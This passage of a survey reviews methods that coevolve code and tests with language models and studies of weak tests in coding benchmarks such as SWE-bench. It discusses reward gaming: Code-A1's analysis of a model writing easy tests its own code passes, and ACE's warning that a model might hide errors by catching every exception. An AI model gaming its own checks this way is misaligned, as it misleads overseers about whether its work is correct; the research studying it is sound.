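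Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao coevolved programs and unit tests in 2007. In *BACE*, Silva and Perera (2026) describe their method as applying Hillis's idea of coevolving tests to programs.

Arcuri and Yao started from a formal specification, which served as the oracle. For a sorting program, the specification might require the output to be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A computer can check both conditions for any input, so nobody has to supply the expected output. The search can then safely reward tests for making programs fail, as Hillis did.

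Most developers describe what they want in ordinary language, which a computer can't check in this way. Later systems therefore have to judge the programs and the tests by each other.

### One generation of CoCoEvo

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoEvo*, use only a description and a function header. A language model writes ten programs and about ten tests to begin with. Each generation then has four steps:

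1. **New programs.** The language model writes ten more programs by mutation or crossover. In mutation, it rewrites one program using a different approach. In crossover, it compares two programs and writes a new one that combines their useful parts. Early generations use mostly mutation and later ones mostly crossover.
2. **Selection of programs.** CoCoEvo runs the old and new programs on the current tests and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
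3. **New tests.** The model receives the existing tests and the best program, with a mark on each line to show whether any test runs it. It writes tests to reach the remaining lines. If the tests already cover every line, it looks for untested boundary cases.
4. **Selection of tests.** CoCoEvo runs the surviving programs on all the tests and chooses which tests to keep.

A program's score comes from CodeT, an earlier method:

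F(i) = √g × k

Here k is the number of tests that program i passes, and g is the number of programs that pass exactly the same tests. The formula assumes that correct programs agree, while incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways.

Each test has two scores, confidence and discrimination:

C(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ M(i, t) F(i)

D(t) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

CoCoEvo scores each test on confidence and discrimination. Confidence is high when high-scoring programs pass the test. Discrimination depends on the share of programs that pass, and is 1 when half pass and 0 when all or none do. CoCoEvo keeps the tests that no other test dominates on these two scores, then removes those with below-average confidence.

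### How a wrong test and a wrong program support each other

In this invented example, the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Program A is correct. Programs B and C sort the list and take the second number from the top, which gives the wrong answer when the largest number appears twice. Test T2 contains the same mistake.

| | T1: [1, 2, 3] gives 2 | T2: [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong) | T3: [4, 4, 1] gives 1 | Program's score |
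|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| B (wrong) | pass | pass | fail | 2.83 |
| C (wrong) | pass | pass | fail | 2.83 |
| Confidence | 2.55 | 1.89 | 0.67 | |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | |

B and C outscore A because there are two of them. Their higher scores give T2 a higher confidence than T3. Since the two tests discriminate equally well, T2 dominates T3, so CoCoEvo discards T3, the only test that exposes the bug. T2 survives the last filter if the average covers all three tests.

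On the two remaining tests, A's score falls from 2 to 1, while B's and C's scores stay the same, so A is now the first program dropped when there isn't room for all of them. This kind of collusion between programs and tests can arise even if nothing rewards it, because one model wrote both and misread the description the same way each time.

### CoCoEvo's results

Li and colleagues tested CoCoEvo on 80 programming contest problems published after March 2024, with the example inputs and outputs removed. They checked each final program against the contest site's own tests, an average of 644 per problem. Every method could call the model 100 times to write or repair code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

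| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program at random | 35.3% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Self-Repair, using generated tests | 33.0% | 42.0% | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| CodeT | 46.3% | 47.5% | 41.3% | 72.5% |
| CoCoEvo | 49.8% | 55.8% | 45.0% | 76.3% |

Self-Repair asks the model to fix a program that fails tests. With generated tests it did worse than picking a program at random, presumably because wrong tests led the model to break working code.

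CoCoEvo solves about three more problems than CodeT with three of the models and six or seven more with Qwen. The researchers repeated the final choice of program five times but not the search, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between searches.

With Qwen, CoCoEvo's results depended on how it scored tests. When it rewarded tests for making programs fail, it solved only 37% of the problems, fewer than random choice did. Wrong tests make correct programs fail, so this rule fills the population with wrong tests. Rewarding tests that programs passed gave 51.5%, and scoring tests on both confidence and discrimination gave 55.8%.

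CoCoEvo solved 51.8% of the problems when its tests did not evolve, so coevolution added four percentage points, or about three problems. Using a fixed crossover rate instead of a rising one lowered the score by slightly more than that.

### Treating a pass as uncertain evidence

BACE, the system by Silva and Perera, gives every program and every test a belief, which is the estimated probability that it is correct. All generated programs and tests start at 0.2. The system assumes that a correct program always passes a valid test, but allows for misleading passes:

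| Program | Test | Assumed chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | α = 0.1 |
| Wrong | Valid | β = 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | γ = 0.25 |

BACE also anchors its search with the one to three examples that normally come with a programming problem. It treats these examples as certainly valid throughout.

When a program with belief b passes a generated test, the odds that the test is valid are multiplied by

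(b + β(1 − b)) / (αb + γ(1 − b))

The top is the chance of a pass if the test is valid, and the bottom is the chance if it is wrong. When the program fails the test, the factor is

(1 − β)(1 − b) / ((1 − α)b + (1 − γ)(1 − b))

BACE can also shrink these updates with a learning rate. The example below leaves them at full size.

Suppose the description of the second-largest task includes the example that [7, 7, 2] gives 2. Program A passes this anchor. A correct program would certainly pass, and a wrong one would pass with probability 0.2, so the odds that program A is correct rise fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.25, which is a belief of 0.56. Programs B and C fail, so the belief that either is correct drops to 0.

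BACE then uses these beliefs to assess the tests. A fails T2, which multiplies T2's odds by 0.43. B and C pass it, but a pass by a program that is certainly wrong multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. T2's odds become 0.25 × 0.43 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.07, which is a belief of 0.06. The same calculation raises the belief in T3 to 0.52.

The result depends on which example the description includes. If the example is "[1, 2, 3] gives 2", all three programs pass the anchor, and the two wrong programs outvote the correct one.

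| | Starting belief | Anchor [7, 7, 2] | Anchor [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Programs B and C (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Test T2 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Test T3 (valid) | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Anchoring therefore protects against shared mistakes only if an example exposes them. The formula also counts B and C as separate pieces of evidence, although they share one mistake.

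After assessing the tests, BACE updates the programs' odds again, using the belief assigned to each test at the start of the generation. A test with a belief of 0.2 has little influence. Passing it multiplies a program's odds by 1.17, and failing it multiplies them by 0.95.

### Keeping different programs and tests

BACE runs for ten generations and changes only one population at a time. Most new programs come from debugging, in which BACE gives the language model a program and some of the tests the program fails, favoring tests it rates as more likely to be correct.

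An early version of Silva and Perera's method kept the programs and tests with the highest beliefs, and the populations drifted towards trivial tests and wrong solutions. They then added an entropy score like CoCoEvo's, but the search still discarded tests that caught unusual behaviour. The final version groups tests that give the same results on every program and keeps one test from each group. It also groups programs with identical results and tries to keep the best program from each group.

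When two programs agree on every test, the language model writes a script that generates inputs on which they might differ. If their outputs do differ, BACE stores both answers as competing tests. At least one must be wrong, and BACE relies on its belief updates to work out which.

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 problems published after March 2025 and ran each method three times. They compared it with CodeSIM, which plans and simulates programs instead of generating tests. BACE solved 66.7% of the problems with GPT-5-Mini (CodeSIM 64.2%), 72.5% with GPT-OSS-120b (67.5%) and 29.6% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (24.2%). The 2.5-point difference on GPT-5-Mini is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.4 points for BACE and 7.5 for CodeSIM. Both GPT models ran at low reasoning settings, so BACE might add less when a model reasons for longer.

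The ablation used the 37 hardest problems and GPT-OSS-120b.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program | 26.1% |
| Choose from the first population, using anchors | 29.7% |
| Choose from the first population, using anchors and generated tests | 33.3% |
| Evolve programs, using anchors | 41.4% |
| Evolve programs, using anchors and fixed generated tests | 44.1% |
| Evolve programs and tests | 49.6% |

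Evolving the programs brought the largest improvement. Evolving the tests as well added 5.5 points, or two problems out of 37, which is less than the standard deviations for the last two rows (7.8 and 5.6 points).

### Repairing whole projects

In *Beyond Fixed Tests*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply coevolution to bug reports in large software projects. Their system, Agent-CoEvo, uses language models that can search files and run code. One agent reproduces the reported bug and finds the lines that are probably responsible. Two other agents then write ten code patches and ten test patches.

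A new test has to fail on the unrepaired project, because otherwise it doesn't capture the bug. Agent-CoEvo then runs every patch against every test. A patch's fitness is the number of tests it passes multiplied by the number of patches with identical results. A test's fitness is the total fitness of the patches that pass it. The best patch and the best test survive unchanged, and the language model produces the rest of the next generation by crossover.

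This scoring is more vulnerable to shared mistakes than CoCoEvo's because it leaves out the square root. In the example with A, B and C, the wrong programs would score 4 each and the correct one 2. It also doesn't measure discrimination, so a test that every patch passes gets the highest fitness. Requiring tests to fail on the original project rules out many trivial ones, but the published algorithm applies this check only to the first population.

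With DeepSeek-V3, Agent-CoEvo fixed 41.3% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from Python projects. KGCompass, the best of the other systems using DeepSeek-V3, fixed 36.7%. On a related benchmark, 46.4% of Agent-CoEvo's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, compared with 38.0% for AssertFlip, a test generator that used GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues took the rivals' results from earlier reports, so the conditions weren't identical. The choice of model alone can matter more than these differences. Another rival, Moatless Tools, fixed 30.7% with DeepSeek-V3 and 39.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

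In the ablation, the full system fixed 39.3% of the bugs after three generations, compared with 33.3% without the agent that writes tests and 33.7% with tests but no evolution. Neither the test-writing agent nor evolution helped much without the other. But no version evolved the code patches against a fixed set of generated tests, an approach that accounted for much of the improvement in both CoCoEvo and BACE.

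### Training models to write code and tests

CoCoEvo, BACE and Agent-CoEvo leave the language model unchanged and start over on each problem. CURE, Code-A1 and ACE use the outcomes to update the model's weights. Like GPT-Red, these three count as coevolution only in the broad sense.

All three also rely on trusted material during training, so they don't face the full oracle problem.

| System | What writes the code and tests | What a generated test contains | Trusted material |
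|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | One model | Input and expected output | Reliable tests for each problem |
| Code-A1 | Two models | Input and expected output | A correct program for each problem |
| ACE | One model, with separate added weights for each role | Input only | Reliable tests for each problem |

### CURE and the value of an unreliable test

In CURE, Wang and colleagues work out when unreliable tests can still identify the better program. Let p_u be the chance that a generated test is correct. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability p₀₁ and a wrong test with probability p₀₀. A correct program is assumed to pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. On a random test, its chance of passing exceeds the wrong program's by

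μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

If μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than the incorrect one, given enough independent tests. After training with CURE, p₀₁ was 36.5% and p₀₀ was 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is correct.

But independence is a strong assumption. When the model misreads a description, its wrong programs tend to pass its wrong tests, which raises p₀₀. If p₀₀ were 90%, about 59% of the tests would have to be correct.

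CURE estimates μ from a matrix of 16 programs and 16 generated tests. It uses the reliable tests to decide which programs are correct. A generated test that every correct program passes gains a point for each wrong program that fails it. A generated test that at least one correct program fails loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. In the earlier example, T3 would score 2, T1 would score 0 and T2 would score −2.

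The reward for code depends only on the reliable tests. The generated tests can therefore affect the model's coding only indirectly, through the weights it uses to write both code and tests.

Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the test accuracy of the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models by an average of 37.8 percentage points, but their code accuracy by only 5.3 points. When each model wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose one, code accuracy rose by 9 points. CURE's main benefit is therefore better tests, which help most when there are several programs to choose from.

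### Code-A1 and collusion

If one model writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code when it writes the tests, it can earn easy rewards by writing tests the code is sure to pass. *Code-A1* calls this self-collusion.

The system's own reward formulas show how it can happen. Let p be the share of generated tests that the code passes and v the share of tests that are valid. Leaving out earlier tests, the rewards are

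R_code = p

R_test = 0.5v + 0.5(1 − p)

If one model earned both rewards, its total would be 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.5v, which increases with p, so the model would do best by making its tests easy. Valid tests that the code always passes would earn 1.5, while valid tests that it passes 40% of the time would earn only 1.2.

With separate models, the test writer receives only R_test. The easy tests earn it 0.5 and the harder ones 0.8, so writing easy tests to help the code pass would lower its reward. Code-A1 can therefore safely show the code to the test writer, which can look for faults specific to that code.

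Using separate models to write the code and the tests removes the incentive to collude, but the two can still make the same mistakes because they start from the same weights. Code-A1 addresses this by running every generated test on a correct program and correcting the expected output if it is wrong. It also stores tests that the code model fails and reuses them until the model learns to pass them.

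The table shows average accuracy on three coding benchmarks.

| Training method | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed, human-written tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| One model that can't see the code when writing tests | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1's lead over human-written tests is between 0.35 and 1.01 points. Each model answered every problem 32 times, which reduces sampling noise, but the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The paper calls the fixed tests human-annotated, but the training problems come from KodCode, whose title describes it as a synthetic dataset, so it is also uncertain how much human work went into those tests.

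The test writer's access to the code seems to matter. In the smallest system, average accuracy fell to 55.00% when the test writer could no longer see the code. Without the store of earlier failures, average accuracy was 55.78%.

In one example, a program had to find unique sets of three numbers that add up to a target. It passed the fixed tests even though it sometimes returned the same set twice. By the end of training, the test writer was producing lists with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

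### ACE's tests without expected outputs

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by having the model generate only inputs. A program fails if it crashes or runs for too long. Training favours inputs that make some programs fail and others succeed, and discards any input that makes all of them fail, since that input may be invalid.

The drawback is that a program can return a wrong answer and still pass. All three programs in the second-largest example would pass every test. ACE therefore also uses reliable tests to choose which programs to train on. Huang and colleagues warn that a model might learn to write code that catches every exception, hiding errors instead of fixing them.

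ACE raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 41.7% to 46.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 23.2% to 29.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the ablation, the full 4-billion-parameter system scores 34.8% on what appears to be the same benchmark, with no explanation for the difference.

Comparisons between these systems are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues report that CURE's 4-billion-parameter model solved 33.2% of the problems in LiveCodeBench version 2, while Wang and colleagues report 74.9% for the same model and version. This model reasons at length before it answers, so a tighter limit on output length might explain some of the gap. The two papers roughly agree on CURE's 7-billion-parameter model (33.5% and 31.2%).

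### Coevolution or extra model calls

Systems that evolve programs call the language model many times, and extra attempts alone can find more correct programs. CoCoEvo provides the best evidence that extra attempts don't fully explain these systems' gains. With the same 100 calls for code, Qwen solved more problems when only the programs evolved than with CodeT, and still more when the tests evolved too. These gains come from how the calls were used, though the number of calls for writing tests may have differed and each gain was only three or four problems.

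BACE doesn't include a comparable experiment. Its sampling baselines chose from the first population, while the evolving versions generated more programs after that. Some of the increase from 33.3% to 44.1% may therefore come from the extra attempts.

Agent-CoEvo's success rate rose from 33.7% after one generation to 41.3% after five, while the average cost per bug rose from $0.32 to $1.11. A baseline that spent the same $1.11 on independent patches and chose among them with generated tests would show how much of the increase depended on evolution. Without the test-writing agent, the system did no better after three generations than the full system did after one, which suggests that more patches alone don't help much.

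For the systems that train weights, the amount of training matters more than the number of calls. Huang and colleagues gave every version in their ablation the same computing budget. Replacing ACE's trained test generator with random tests lowered accuracy on CodeContests from 34.8% to 30.7%, so the choice of tests had an effect beyond their number.

Code-A1 includes a more direct check of whether the tests have to change during training. Its developers used the finished test writer to generate a fixed set of tests, then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter code model on them. That model reached 56.75%, compared with 56.95% for the one trained against changing tests. Coevolution may have helped produce a good test writer, but once that existed, a fixed set of its tests worked almost as well as changing ones.

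## Harder tests for models that write code

Coevolving tests with programs can produce better programs, and similar searches can improve the benchmarks used to rank code models. A benchmark normally counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. HumanEval, an early and widely used benchmark, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024). A program that gives the right output on those few inputs gets full credit, even if it fails on other inputs.

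SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports from the last section, applies the same rule to patches, using tests from the developers' own fix. Some tests fail before the fix and must pass afterwards, while others already pass and must keep passing. The developers wrote these tests to check their own patch, so the tests may miss mistakes that only other patches make.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by coding agents left out this conversion but still passed, because the original test used only passwords that were already text.

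Tests can make two kinds of error:

| | Passes every test | Fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | Right result | Wrongly rejected, because a test is too strict or simply wrong |
| **Incorrect program** | Wrongly accepted, because the tests are too weak | Right result |

Adding tests can only move programs from the left column to the right. This corrects the result for an incorrect program but makes the result wrong for a correct one.

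### Hacks on Codeforces

On Codeforces, a programming contest site, contestants can "hack" a rival's solution that has passed the site's tests by submitting an input that makes it fail. They gain points for a successful hack and lose points for an unsuccessful one, which discourages guessing.

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded (about 39%, although the paper gives 42.1%). Roughly three quarters of the successful hacks made the program return a wrong answer, and most of the others made it exceed its time limit.

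The published dataset contains 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems, along with the problem descriptions. It leaves out 104,765 successful hacks because Codeforces shortens long inputs in its records. The omitted hacks probably include many time-limit hacks, which often need the longest input allowed.

The dataset has source code for only 2,196 of the broken programs. Codeforces doesn't let crawlers collect submissions, so Hort and Moonen had to match the hacks to an older collection from 2018. For most hacks, researchers can therefore see the input that broke the program but not the program. The inputs are enough to build harder tests for a problem, but not to study how contestants used the code to find them.

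### How CodeHacker breaks programs

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automate hacking with a language model that reads the problem and the target program. The model can run the program on small inputs to check its suspicions before it plans an attack. It has three ways to produce an input:

- **Stress testing** uses very large inputs or extreme structures, such as a graph in which every point connects to every other.
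- **Targeted generation** aims at one suspected fault, such as a forgotten boundary case or an algorithm that is sometimes too slow.
- **Anti-hash attacks** work on programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers calculated from the strings. The attack finds two different strings with the same hash, so the program treats them as equal.

One anti-hash method generates random strings until two have the same hash. If there are M possible hashes, about 1.18√M strings give an even chance of a collision. For four billion possible hashes, that is about 75,000 strings.

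Each input must also meet the limits in the problem description, which a program called a validator checks. Another program, the checker, decides whether an output is correct. The checker matters most when a problem has several right answers.

CodeHacker attacks these two programs before it attacks any solutions. It looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts, wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and legal inputs and correct outputs that they reject, then repairs the faults it finds. One existing validator allowed about two million pairs of friends in a problem whose limit was 100,000, so a correct program could have run out of time. Human experts had to help in fewer than 5% of cases.

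CodeHacker gets the expected output for a hack by running a solution already known to be correct, never from the language model. This largely avoids the oracle problem but limits the method to problems that somebody has solved.

CodeHacker's target programs had all passed a public dataset's weaker tests but failed the official ones, so they were already known to be wrong. CodeHacker broke 64.83% of them with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini, and 23.76% with DeepSeek when its reasoning mode was off. These rates measure how often CodeHacker finds a fault that exists, not how common such faults are among all accepted solutions.

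Most of the success seems to come from the model's ability to read code. Without the loop that lets it revise failed attempts, GPT-5-Mini still broke 46.60% of the programs. Removing any other component lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

With the hacks added, the public dataset's tests reject about 96% of known wrong programs, up from about 85%. This probably overstates how well the tests would catch new mistakes, because CodeHacker built the hacks against wrong programs from the same collection. The share of supposedly correct programs that pass fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to hidden bugs in those programs, but it could also reflect errors in the new tests. Experts checked 600 of the hacks and found them all valid.

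Shi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the dataset with and without the hacks. On 287 problems from another contest site, the model trained with the hacks solved 134 on its first attempt, the one trained without them solved 126, and the untrained model solved 122. These gains are small enough to be due to chance.

### Tests against deliberately faulty programs

CodeHacker starts from programs that are already wrong. AdverTest, presented by Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, creates its own. It builds on mutation testing, in which a "mutant" is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault. A test kills a mutant if it fails on the mutant but passes on the original. The mutation score is

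S = killed mutants / all mutants that compile

AdverTest uses two language-model agents. One writes tests and the other writes mutants, each of which changes a single line. After running the tests, the system shows the test writer every surviving mutant to try to kill. The mutant writer then adds new faults on lines that no test has run and on lines where earlier mutants survived, and the test writer gets the last turn.

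Chang and colleagues tested AdverTest on real bugs from Java projects, 200 from the Defects4J collection and 47 from GrowingBugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one of a method's tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

| Method | How it writes tests | Defects4J | GrowingBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randoop | Random generation with feedback | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| EvoSuite | Evolutionary search for tests that run more code | 44.4% | 40.4% |
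| HITS, DeepSeek | Language model, one slice of code at a time | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| AdverTest, DeepSeek | Language model against mutants | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| HITS, GPT-OSS-120B | As above | 33.9% | not tested |
| AdverTest, GPT-OSS-120B | As above | 57.1% | not tested |

EvoSuite's tests ran more of the Defects4J code than AdverTest's did but detected far fewer bugs. Running a faulty line doesn't reveal the fault unless the test also checks the line's effect.

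AdverTest's lead over HITS is less certain with DeepSeek. On GrowingBugs, the lead is two bugs. On Defects4J, Chang and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.003), but they combined the results for both language models. Much of that difference comes from GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap was 23 points, compared with 5 for DeepSeek.

All the methods generated their tests from the fixed version of each program. The results therefore show whether the tests would catch a reintroduced bug, which is easier than finding an unknown bug in new code. In one case, a chart library crashed when a block was wider than its container. AdverTest found the bug after a mutant replaced `Math.max` with `Math.min` in the corrected code, which recreated the original fault. This mutation wouldn't have been possible before the fix, because the code had no such line.

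In an ablation on 50 bugs with GPT-OSS-120B, the full system detected 54%. A version with a single round of test writing detected 26%, but it also had far fewer attempts. A fairer comparison is with a version that kept the repeated rounds but told the test writer only that some mutants had survived. It detected 40%, so seeing the mutants accounted for seven more bugs. When a traditional rule-based tool replaced the mutant writer, the system detected 46%.

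The mutation score rose after each of the test writer's turns and fell whenever new mutants arrived, so it couldn't show progress on its own. Detection of the real bugs, an outside measure, rose from 35% to 68% over nine turns.

### Tree search with an attacker

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, set programs and tests against each other while a language model is still working on a problem. Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and spends more effort on the branches that have done best. Here, each branch is a series of reasoning steps. From point s, the search chooses the step a with the highest value of

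Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the estimated value of step a, and P is the probability that the language model assigns to that step. N(s) counts visits to s, N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken step a from s, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search repeats a step, which makes the search more likely to try other steps.

One tree belongs to a solver, which writes programs, and the other to an attacker, which looks for inputs on which those programs give different outputs. When the attacker finds such an input, a language model acting as an arbiter reads the problem and decides which output is right. The new test joins a permanent set, and the solver's search lowers the value of the reasoning behind any program that fails it.

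In the earlier example of finding the second-largest number, the input [4, 4, 1] would earn the attacker a reward. The correct program returns 1 and the two wrong ones return 4. A majority vote would choose 4, while an arbiter that reads the description might choose 1. An input on which every program makes the same mistake would earn no reward.

Using the arbiter instead of majority voting makes a large difference. On TACO, a set of contest problems, 79.88% of the tests the arbiter labelled were valid, compared with 37.88% for voting. On APPS, a similar set, the system solved 49.7% of 300 problems with the arbiter and 43.7% with voting. A tree search without an attacker solved about 43%, so the attacker added almost nothing when voting labelled its tests, often with wrong answers.

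These results are for a 4-billion-parameter model. The best rival method solved 43.7% of the APPS problems, 18 fewer problems than AdverMCTS. On TACO, AdverMCTS led by nine problems out of 300.

Li and colleagues also checked how the generated tests treated programs that had passed the public examples. The tests failed 165 of 291 incorrect programs, but also 16.1% of the correct ones. The percentages they report imply these counts:

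| | Passes the generated tests | Fails a generated test |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | 229 | 44 |
| **Incorrect program** | 126 | 165 |

Keeping only the programs that pass the tests raises the share of correct ones from 48% to 65%. This helps when choosing one program from many, but a benchmark that rejected one correct program in six would be hard to trust.

### Which of these methods are coevolutionary

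CodeHacker is adversarial but not coevolutionary, because the program it attacks never changes. AdverTest is coevolutionary in the broad sense, since the tests and the mutants change in response to each other, but the mutants exist only to improve the tests, and the program under test stays the same.

AdverMCTS comes closest to the coevolution described in the previous section, because its programs and tests both change and the value of each depends on the other. Neither AdverTest nor AdverMCTS is strictly evolutionary, because neither breeds new members from a selected population.

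SWE-ABS also uses faulty programs to strengthen tests. A language model first writes tests for relevant code that the existing tests never run. It then writes plausible but faulty patches, and adds tests to reject any that pass all the tests so far. SWE-ABS does this only once, and the faulty patches never adapt to the new tests, so it is adversarial but not coevolutionary.

### How scores and rankings change

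EvalPlus, introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), was the first well-known attempt to strengthen a code benchmark. It used ChatGPT to generate initial inputs, then mutated them to produce many more. Its version of HumanEval had about 80 times as many tests as the original, and models' pass rates fell by an average of 13.6% to 15.3%, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). A version 47 times smaller was about as effective, so most of the extra tests were redundant.

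A fall in scores doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs that pass, and b the share of incorrect programs that pass. The model's score is

score = p · a + (1 − p) · b

If correct programs pass at the same rate for every model, and wrong programs pass at a lower rate that is also the same for every model, models with more correct programs always score higher. The order can change when one model's mistakes are harder to detect than another's. Suppose 60% of model X's programs are correct and 20% of its wrong ones pass, while 55% of model Y's are correct and 40% of its wrong ones pass. If every correct program passes, X scores 68% and Y scores 73%. Tests that catch every mistake would put X ahead, 60% to 55%.

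On contest problems, recent harder tests have lowered models' scores only slightly. Shi and colleagues found that CodeHacker's tests lowered five models' scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points. They report that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini-3.0-Flash, but Gemini led by 0.2 points before and trailed by 0.2 afterwards, so the two were practically tied both times.

Scores on repository benchmarks have changed more. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. These changes exposed 176 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human experts had screened. The corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two systems on Verified fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

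SWE-ABS had a much larger effect on SWE-bench Verified. Its tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about one in five. The scores of the 30 leading systems fell by an average of 14.56 points, and the leader dropped to fifth.

| System | Original score | With SWE-ABS tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
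| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |

These four systems started within two points of each other, or ten problems, so their original order meant little. The new order is also uncertain because it depends on whether the new tests are correct. Earlier studies found lower rates of incorrect patches than SWE-ABS did. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect, and a manual analysis of 251 patches from a single system in which 12.75% passed but were incorrect. SWE-ABS may have caught mistakes that those studies missed, or it may have rejected some good patches.

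The Django example shows how hard this can be to settle. Passing a number as a password breaks the 25 patches. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so some engineers might consider the new test unfair.

### Tests that reject correct programs

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

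The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A patch that fixed the bug without creating that function would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two others as well.
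- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI selected because its model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

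Some models saw the original fixes during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Tests that are too narrow can therefore favor a model that has seen the fix over one that solves the problem independently.

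The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in discrediting this benchmark, because leaked solutions can make rival models look better on it. But the examples of faulty tests are public, so others can check them.

SWE-ABS tries to find overly strict tests as well as weak ones. Its language model writes alternative patches, and three models vote on whether each is equivalent to the developers' fix. If a test rejects a patch voted equivalent, the system loosens the test. This would help with a test that requires a particular function name, if one of the alternative patches uses a different name. However, the method depends on the three models' judgement, and they could all miss the same bug in a patch.

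OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which it found much less evidence of memorised solutions. Its tests may be just as weak as those of SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of its problems, they strengthened the tests about as often as they had on SWE-bench Verified.

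## Comparing the robustness of models with evolved tests

The stricter coding benchmarks changed some rankings even though every system took the same tests. Comparing models is even harder with evolved tests, because a search adapts its tests to one target model.

In this invented example, a tester wants to know which of two models, A and B, is more robust. The tester evolves two tests from each of 100 starting inputs, one against A and one against B, then runs both models on both sets of tests. The table shows the share of tests that each model fails.

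| Model | Tests evolved against A | Tests evolved against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 55% | 40% |

A tester using only the first set would call B more robust by 35 points, while one using only the second would call A more robust by the same amount. Both models average 40% across the two sets, but only because the sets are the same size.

The same table allows two fairer comparisons, and they disagree. On the tests evolved against each model, A fails 60% and B fails 55%, which slightly favours B. On the tests evolved against the other model, A fails 20% and B fails 25%, which slightly favours A. Differences of five points on 100 tests could easily be chance.

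### Bias from the model used in the search

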